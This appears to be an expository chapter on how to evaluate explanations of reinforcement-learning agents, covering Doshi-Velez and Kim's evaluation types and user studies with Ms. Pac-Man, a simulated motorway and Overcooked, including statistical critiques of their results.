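Domain knowledge affects how long an explanation seems. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that experience determines how people group individual facts into units. A doctor may see two familiar patterns in a list of ten measurements where her patient sees ten unrelated numbers, so the number of items is a poor measure of how much a person has to take in.

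The fidelity a reader needs depends on the consequences of an error. "It takes the shorter aisle" can occasionally be wrong without harming the passer-by, but "it stops for people" can't. Averaging fidelity over all situations would hide this difference, as it did for the rules that copied the pole-balancing agent.

Sometimes the best choice is to give no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim see no need for one if mistakes have no serious consequences, or if people have studied and tested a system well enough to trust it. For a passer-by who can't influence the robot's route, a physical barrier may be more useful than an explanation of the robot's priorities.

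### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim also distinguish three ways to evaluate explanations. In an application-grounded evaluation, people use the explanation while doing the real task, or part of it. For example, to test an explanation meant to help doctors make diagnoses, researchers have doctors make diagnoses with it. The researchers should also compare it with explanations written by human colleagues, which is a much tougher standard than comparing it with no explanation.

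A human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task, often with lay people. Participants might predict what a system will do, say what change would make it do something else, or pick the better of two explanations. A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers measure a proxy, such as the number of branches in a decision tree.

| Evaluation | Example | What it can establish about fit | What it leaves open |
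|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Doctors prescribing in a simulated ward | Whether these experts do this task better with the explanation | Whether other experts or other tasks would give the same result |
| Human-grounded | Online participants predicting a StarCraft agent's next action | Whether people can understand and use this form of explanation | Whether it helps experts, or anyone with more at stake |
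| Functionally-grounded | Rules rebuilt from a text, compared with an agent's recorded actions | Whether the explanation is short enough or faithful enough to be worth testing on people | Whether anybody understands it |

A proxy for explanation quality, such as the size of a decision tree, is only as good as the human experiments behind it. Cutting a tree from eight branches to four counts as progress if experiments have already shown that people similar to the intended reader do better with smaller trees. Proxies are also reasonable when a method is not yet ready to be tested on people, or when such a test would be unethical.

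Simplified tasks, unlike real ones, let researchers change one criterion at a time. For example, they could give everyone the same explanation but allow half the group ten seconds and the other half two minutes, which would be hard to arrange in intensive care.

Doshi-Velez and Kim ask researchers to match the evaluation to the claim. They also imagine a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and measured performance in each cell. Software could then use patterns in the table to suggest methods for a new task, much as a film service recommends films. Filling the table would be expensive because every cell requires an experiment in a real application.

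### Guessing what Ms. Pac-Man is after

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) ran a human-grounded test of four kinds of explanation in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward. One agent gained a point for every dot it ate, and another for every power pill or ghost it ate. The third gained half a point for each step it survived. The fourth lost half a point for each step it survived, so its best policy was to find a ghost and die.

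The researchers recruited 100 people online. For each question, participants saw a picture of the game with an explanation of one agent's decision, and chose which of the four goals that agent had. Each of the 20 pictures appeared with all four agents, so participants couldn't work out the goal from the picture alone and would probably score about 25% without an explanation. Participants answered four questions with each kind of explanation, for a total of 1,600 answers.

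| Explanation | What people saw | Correct goal | Average rating of understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training clips | A video of the agent acting in a similar recorded position | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecasts | A chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps, with a summary by a language model | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | For example, that the agent will move left | 28.7% | 3.50 |
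| SARFA | A saliency map for the chosen move | 22.5% | 3.23 |

With reward forecasts, participants beat chance mostly because they recognised the agent that tried to die. It was the only one with negative rewards, so the minus sign was enough to identify it, yet only 51 of 101 answers were correct. For the other three agents, 89 of 299 answers were correct, or 30%. Their goals all bring positive rewards and differ only in the size and frequency of those rewards. Participants mistook the surviving agent for the dot-eating one 42 times and recognised it 27 times.

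A similar check weakens the result for explanations that described the next action in words. People did best on the agent whose goal was to survive, with 46 correct answers out of 100, but they also chose "survive" in 36% of all their answers. If they favoured that goal, they would have been right about it fairly often without learning anything. Knowing the next action sometimes didn't help, because agents with different goals would have made the same move.

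With SARFA, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Its maps had helped club players solve chess puzzles, where the marked pieces were part of the solution. A map that marks a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man doesn't show whether the agent wants to reach the ghost or avoid it. The comparison is loose because the readers and the game also differed, but it fits the idea that a method can suit one task and fail at another.

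The clips were the only explanation that beat chance for every goal, but people who saw them still confused goals that look alike on the screen. They mistook eating dots for hunting pills and ghosts slightly more often than they identified it correctly. The ranking also depends on the question. Towers and colleagues asked about a long-term goal, and they had developed both of the top methods themselves to show what an agent will do or gain in the future. A question about which object influenced the next move might have reversed the order.

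### Confidence and the feeling of understanding

People's ratings of how well they understood each explanation would have misled a designer. They felt they understood a written statement of the next action almost as well as the clips, but their answers were much less accurate with the statement than with the clips. They rated the reward forecasts lowest, but their answers with them were the second most accurate.

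Confidence in single answers was not a much better guide. Participants felt confident or very confident about 859 of their 1,600 answers, and about 38% of those were right, compared with 31% of the rest. For the clips, confidence tended to rise with accuracy. For the next action in words, participants were very confident about 48 answers, but only 21% of those were right, which is below chance.

*Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025), a thesis that describes the study more fully, reports a correlation of 0.16 between people's average confidence and their accuracy. Nobody told participants whether their answers were right, and accuracy didn't improve between the first question and the last. A supervisor who sees where the robot goes every day would have a chance to correct her confidence, unlike a passer-by who meets it once.

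### Do readers' traits matter?

Towers and colleagues also tried to predict each person's accuracy from age, gender, education, and experience with AI and with Ms. Pac-Man. These traits together accounted for 22.1% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.221). The researchers concluded that no trait predicted performance.

The number supports a weaker conclusion. The traits supply 13 independent pieces of information about each person, and 13 random facts about 100 people would account for about 13% of the variation by luck. The usual correction for this gives

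$$1-(1-0.221)\times\frac{99}{86}\approx 0.10$$

So the traits may have had a modest effect, or very little. The scores also ran from 6% to 56%, which is roughly the spread that luck would produce over 16 questions if all 100 people were equally good at the task. A test this noisy can't show much about differences between people.

More importantly, the calculation used each person's overall accuracy across all four explanations. Suppose that people who know some machine learning did better with reward forecasts, and people who know none did better with clips. Both groups could have the same overall accuracy, and the R² would not reflect the difference, even though it would justify giving them different explanations. The 39 people with experience of AI averaged 33.0% and the other 61 averaged 36.2%, but these averages also combine all four explanations.

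Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, looked for such a pattern. They showed a simulated car on a three-lane motorway to 231 people recruited online. The car's policy was a small decision tree, and each person saw it in one of four formats: the tree, a paragraph of text, a simplified text or a short program. All four had the same content and described the policy exactly, so fidelity could not explain any difference in results between them.

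Participants predicted the car's next moves in four clips, first without the explanation and then with it, and rated their confidence each time. The researchers combined these into a score:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_{a,i}\,\delta_{a,i} - \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_{b,i}\,\delta_{b,i}$$

Here $\delta$ is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, $c$ is confidence from 0.2 to 1, and $a$ and $b$ stand for after and before the explanation. A person who predicts wrongly with confidence 0.6 before the explanation and correctly with confidence 0.8 after it gains 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 on that clip. Unlike a plain rating, this score penalizes confidence in a wrong answer.

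People got over one more of four predictions right with the tree than with either text, but they rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree. The more computer science experience people had, the further the simplified text fell behind the tree and the program on the prediction score. Experience also reduced the advantage of both texts over the program in usefulness ratings.

This is stronger evidence for matching than the R² is against it, because it concerns how a trait changes the effect of a format. The evidence is still limited, since only 46 of the 231 people, about a dozen per format, reported any computer science experience, and they rated it themselves. Tambwekar and Gombolay suggest replacing the self-rating with a short quiz. The tree was also only three levels deep, and even experienced readers might not be able to follow a larger one.

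Experience with the task can also matter. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) reports that in an earlier experiment on teamwork in Minecraft (*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*), novices played better when the agent reported what it was doing, while experts did worse with explanations. However, the researchers in the Minecraft experiment had classed people as novices or experts afterwards, by how well they performed.

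Fernandes and Sardinha tested 38 people who cooked soup with an agent in the game Overcooked. The agent announced its current subtask, such as fetching an onion, in text, in speech or not at all. Average scores were 114 points with announcements and 125 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who received announcements seemed to improve faster over the four games (p = 0.087), but the fitted trends suggest they began about 18 points behind and had not quite caught up by the end. Nearly all participants were experienced gamers, so the study can't show whether novices would have gained more.

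The clearest effect was on how people felt. Those who heard the announcements rated their bond with the agent at 3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for text and 4.7 for no announcements. The agent chose its subtask afresh at every step, so a true announcement could be out of date a moment later. Fernandes and Sardinha suspect that people took speech as a promise, whereas some of those with text didn't notice it. This is only one possible reason for the lower ratings, because the speech group had ten people and the computer voices varied between browsers. Still, it suggests that for a teammate, fidelity also requires an explanation to stay true long enough to act on.

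### Measuring what people can do

Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers should judge explanations by what people do with them, not only by how people rate them. A rating may depend on who gives it and on the wording of the question, yet researchers often treat good ratings as proof that an explanation has achieved its purpose. Gyevnar and Towers propose several objective measures for debugging an agent and working with one. Some of these also resemble what a passer-by or supervisor has to do.

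| What people do | A reader with a similar task | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the agent's next action | Passer-by | It may be easy to guess, and one action reveals little about a long task |
| Identify its overall goal | Developer | Researchers must train several agents with different rewards |
| Identify its next sub-goal | Shift supervisor | Researchers have no agreed definition of a sub-goal |
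| Say what change would alter its action | Accident investigator | A counterfactual explanation may contain the answer |
| Work with it to complete a task | Co-worker | A team may do well without the explanation |

Researchers can also record how long people take with any of these, although time is a noisy measure. Gyevnar and Towers also recommend that every study include a group that gets no explanation. Without one, a high score may just mean that the questions were easy.

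Self-reports are still useful for finding out whether people will use an explanation. The drivers' tree in the motorway study, for example, can't help someone who refuses to read it. Asking people how confident they are in their answers to an objective test also identifies those who are sure of a wrong answer, and they may be worse off than people with no explanation.

### Crowdworkers in place of developers

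Towers and colleagues present goal identification as a simulation of debugging, which is a developer's job, but they tested it on people recruited online, most of whom had no experience of AI. This practice is common because developers are expensive and hard to recruit, and choosing between four goals in a familiar game takes no programming.

If people without training can recognise an agent's goal from a clip, a developer probably can too. A poor result from untrained people is much harder to interpret. Understanding the reward forecasts requires some idea of how agents add up rewards over time, and one participant wrote that they would not feel confident reading such graphs without more mathematics. Towers accepts that the forecasts may suit only people with technical knowledge, so an accuracy of 35% among crowdworkers is no reason for a developer to reject them.

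The task would also be simpler than debugging even if the participants were developers. A developer usually knows what reward the agent was trained on and wants to know whether it has learned something else. She can also test her ideas on the agent, while the participants saw one picture at a time. Gyevnar and Towers warn that an explanation for debugging may help a researcher without helping an end user decide when to trust an agent. Likewise, an explanation that helps an end user may not help a researcher debug, and this caution applies to the study that Towers later published.

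To test a match directly, researchers need at least two kinds of reader, two explanations, and a task that each reader actually does. Suppose developers find 80% of the warehouse robot's faults with a chart of Q-values and 60% with a plain sentence, while supervisors make the right call about overriding the robot 40% of the time with the chart and 65% with the sentence. Developers should then get the chart, and supervisors should get the sentence. If the sentence had been better for both groups, the designer could give it to everyone.
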